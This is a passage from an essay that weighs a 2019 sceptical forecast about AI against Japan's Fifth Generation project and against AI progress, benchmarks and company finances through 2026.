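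Correlation also compares shapes, and the same object can have many shapes. Moya, García and colleagues (1996), in *Projection invariant pattern recognition*, named sensitivity to deformations of the object as its main drawback. Casasent and Psaltis (1976), in *Position, rotation, and scale invariant optical correlation*, had already handled changes of size and rotation within the picture, but a tank has a different shape from the front than from the side. Covering one model at every 10 degrees of heading, from five heights and at ten sizes, would take 1,800 filters however fast the lens was, and a different model would need its own set.

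According to Laser Focus World, the correlator was the only kind of optical computer on sale by 2000, and it was still mostly a laboratory device that needed careful alignment. One new commercial version could recognise objects rotated by up to 45 degrees. By then, digital computers were fast enough for most of the work, and they were more flexible and didn't accumulate noise from step to step. Ozaktas and Kutay describe the 1980s, which covered most of the Fifth Generation project, as a period of relative stagnation for analogue optics, when large commercial uses failed to appear and many researchers moved to other kinds of optical computing.

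## What AI has done since the essay

Locklin's forecast about feasibility failed within a few years. In 2019 he thought a computer that could talk sensibly about almost any subject was as far off as it had been in 1982. By 2026, anybody with a phone could talk to one and usually get a sensible answer. The forecast failed more completely for some of the Japanese planners' goals than for others, because AI passed some of them years ago and meets others only in part.

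### Conversation, translation, speech and images

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people exchange text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a human character. They picked the older GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, so the test partly measures acting. But the Fifth Generation planners only wanted a machine that could converse, which is easier than passing for a person, and GPT-4o could do that.

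The project's translation target was 100,000 words in several languages at 90% accuracy. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), from Meta, describes a single model that translates among 200 languages, or nearly 40,000 source-target pairs, far more than anyone could have covered with hand-written rules. Researchers no longer score translation as a percentage correct, so nobody can check the 90% target directly. Quality is still worse for languages with little written text to learn from.

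Progress in speech recognition was more clear-cut. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe training OpenAI's recogniser, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings. Whisper builds words from fragments instead of choosing them from a fixed list, so the target of 10,000 words no longer means much.

The image search that puzzled Locklin had a workable answer by 2021, when OpenAI researchers described CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training on 400 million captioned pictures makes the lists for matching pairs more similar and the lists for other pairs less similar. To search for "tank in a field", a program turns the phrase into a list, multiplies it number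 by number with the stored list for each picture, adds up the results, and picks the picture with the highest total.

CLIP represents each picture as 512 numbers, so searching the planners' 100,000 images takes about 51 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The optical correlator would have needed about 45 minutes. It would also have needed separate filters for the front and the side of the tank, whereas CLIP was trained on captioned pictures of both.

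### Learning the rules from examples

Builders train a language model to predict text instead of having linguists write its rules. The model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Suppose the training text includes "Aiko is Ben's mother and Ben is Chie's father, so Aiko is Chie's grandmother". Given everything before the last word, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the right word, so the penalty is 2.3 if it gave "grandmother" 10% and 0.1 if it gave 90%. The training program adjusts each number slightly in the direction that shrinks the penalty, then moves on to more text. After enough training, the network does the job of the grandmother rule, although nobody can easily find that rule among the numbers. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems,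 and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers.

This undermines the claim that people must be able to split a goal into parts before they can usefully pursue it. Engineers split up the work of training without anyone splitting "understanding" into sub-problems. They collected text, built faster chips and improved the way the network adjusts itself, and after each change they could see whether the penalty had fallen. The penalty roughly tracked what they wanted, and they had a method that kept lowering it. ICOT also had a measure, inferences per second, but it could have raised that number indefinitely without getting much closer to a machine that could hold a conversation.

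An essay from around 2022, *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, complicates the comparison with 1492. It says that a 1986 paper in *Nature* already had almost all the core technical ideas that make deep learning work, but that the 1980s lacked the data and computing power to show it. "Almost all" may be generous, since the network design behind today's language models dates from 2017. Still, much of what was missing while ICOT was at work was data and computing power, which time and money could supply. One of the crucial ideas was already in print, though nobody could have known it was the right one.

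### Programs from plain language

The planners also wanted computers that write programs from a description in everyday language, and many programmers now work that way. In *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (2026), the programmer George Hotz described his delight when he told a machine in plain English to install terminal software with his own settings and it worked.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how far this goes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. They defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and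 colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon means an even chance of completing a self-contained task of that length whose answer can be checked, which is different from doing half of what an engineer does in three days.

The growth trend is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for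 AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early growth look more impressive than it was, but the rise from one hour to 27 is outside that range.

Even specialists struggle to forecast this a few months ahead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecasts already felt much too conservative. November's 27 hours, on a different set of tasks, is close to the original guess, so Cotra may have given up on it too early. Locklin's complaint about schedules therefore looks sound, since people could pursue the goal without breaking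 it down but couldn't say when they would reach it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objected that such measures have little to do with ordinary work. Naam compared estimates like METR's with data from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside the two companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available in September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. Naam derived the estimates from the models' scores on a general index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But a gap this wide probably also reflects a real difference between tests and work. Work inside a company comes with vague instructions and half-documented systems, and an automatically graded test has to leave most of that out.

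### Expert reasoning

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20 by 20 table, the full formula for either has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but the determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand multiplications. The AI systems proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that no method can keep the number of additions and multiplications below a fixed power of the table's size.

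Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step against explicit logical rules. This kind of checking would have been familiar to ICOT's researchers. Their own theorem prover had to search through the possible steps, and running it on hundreds of processors let it search only slightly deeper. A model trained on a great deal of written mathematics has far fewer steps to search because it can predict which ones are likely to be worth trying. Lean's role gives some support to the reader who thought symbolic methods might still matter, although a learned system found the proof and Lean only confirmed it.

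Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents more broadly by giving them real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a large rise in 13 months, but the professional still did better on most of the projects, and a client who can't tell in advance which ones the AI will do badly has to pay somebody to check them all.

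For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system meant to improve by checking its own work.

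Similarly, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a likely explanation. The measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically and so provide plenty of feedback for reinforcement learning. If that is right, it was much more useful in 2019 to ask whether anybody could easily check the answers to a problem than whether anybody could list its sub-problems. Locklin's scepticism holds up best for work that nobody can assess quickly, such as deciding which research question is worth a year's work.

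### Revenue, commitments and losses

A Japanese ministry funded the Fifth Generation project, which had no customers. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune (2026) covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the Japanese project's entire cost, about $417 million unadjusted for inflation, in a little over two days. The project's spending was small even for its time, never exceeding 1% of what Japan's electronics industry spent on research in a year, according to Tokyo Weekender.

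Having customers doesn't rule out a crash, since the makers of Lisp machines had them too. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and a net loss of $23.3 billion that was mostly an accounting charge. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, chiefly for computing and infrastructure. Revenue would take 13 years to add up to that sum at the third quarter's pace, or less than four if it doubled every year. Quarterly revenue growth had slowed to about 47%, from about 144% the quarter before, though 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year. Anthropic can afford its commitments if growth continues at roughly this rate, but they would be ruinous if it stopped soon.

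A technology can work and still be a bad investment, because its value may go to the people who use it. Suppose an AI service saves a customer $100 and costs $10 to run. A company with no rivals might charge $90 and keep $80. If a rival offers much the same service for $12, the price falls to about $12, the company keeps $2, and the customer is $88 better off. The service is as useful as before, but an investor who paid for $80 of profit has overpaid by a factor of 40. Hotz loves the models and expects AI to create a great deal of value, but for this reason he doubts that the leading AI companies will capture it.

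Seven years after Locklin's essay, the loss of faith he predicted had not arrived among investors, whereas the Lisp machine market collapsed about five years after ICOT opened. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026 valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

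AI's benefits to the wider economy are harder to find than its revenue. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the construction money went on imports. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Anthropic's sales show that customers find the models worth paying for, but data centre construction counts towards GDP whether or not the data centres ever earn back what they cost. Investors eventually need the productivity gains, most of which had not appeared by 2026.

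### China in place of Japan

Locklin was right that an Asian rival would again feature in arguments for spending on AI, but China, unlike Japan in the 1980s, has AI that Americans can download and try. Americans feared Japan's computers before they existed, and when ICOT finally built them, hardly anyone outside the project wanted one. In July 2026, Hotz was running GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on his own machine.

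This also makes the investors' problem worse. Customers left Lisp machines for cheaper workstations that did the job well enough, and they might also leave expensive models for capable ones they can run at home. If AI goes through another winter, a price collapse of this kind seems a more likely cause than a discovery that the models don't work.

### Arguing from past failures

*A Grand Unified Theory of the AI Hype Cycle* (Willison, 2024) summarises the programmer Glyph's proposal that every wave of AI since the 1960s has followed one pattern. Somebody finds a new mechanism, outsiders proclaim it the path to true AI, and it turns out not to be. Meanwhile, practitioners quietly put it to use and play down the AI label. Expert systems fit this pattern well. But the pattern concerns what people call a technology, so it would hold equally whether a mechanism automated one office task or most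 of them.

Tokyo Weekender draws a different lesson from the Fifth Generation project. It compares the project's promise with talking to ChatGPT, and suggests that the world would have had AI 30 years earlier if the project had succeeded. This is hard to believe because, as the magazine notes, the machine was meant to reason over a built-in store of knowledge, and nobody had found a practical way to fill one. The magazine also gives the project some credit for the parallel processing in today's graphics chips, but those chips were developed mainly for video games. They do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which has little in common with ICOT's logic programs.

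*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* argues that researchers had heard for decades what neural networks couldn't do and had proved the doubters wrong, so they tended to dismiss the next doubter too. It calls this an error of extrapolation. Locklin made the same error in reverse when he inferred from the failure of one AI programme that another, which used a different method, would also fail.

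Locklin treated talk of imminent AGI as out of touch with reality, a judgement that is much harder to defend after the results of 2026. His better argument was about particular problems, and it can still be tested against new results. He argued that predicting who will commit a crime or do well in a job is hard, and that recent research had found elaborate AI methods barely beat simple statistical formulas at such tasks.
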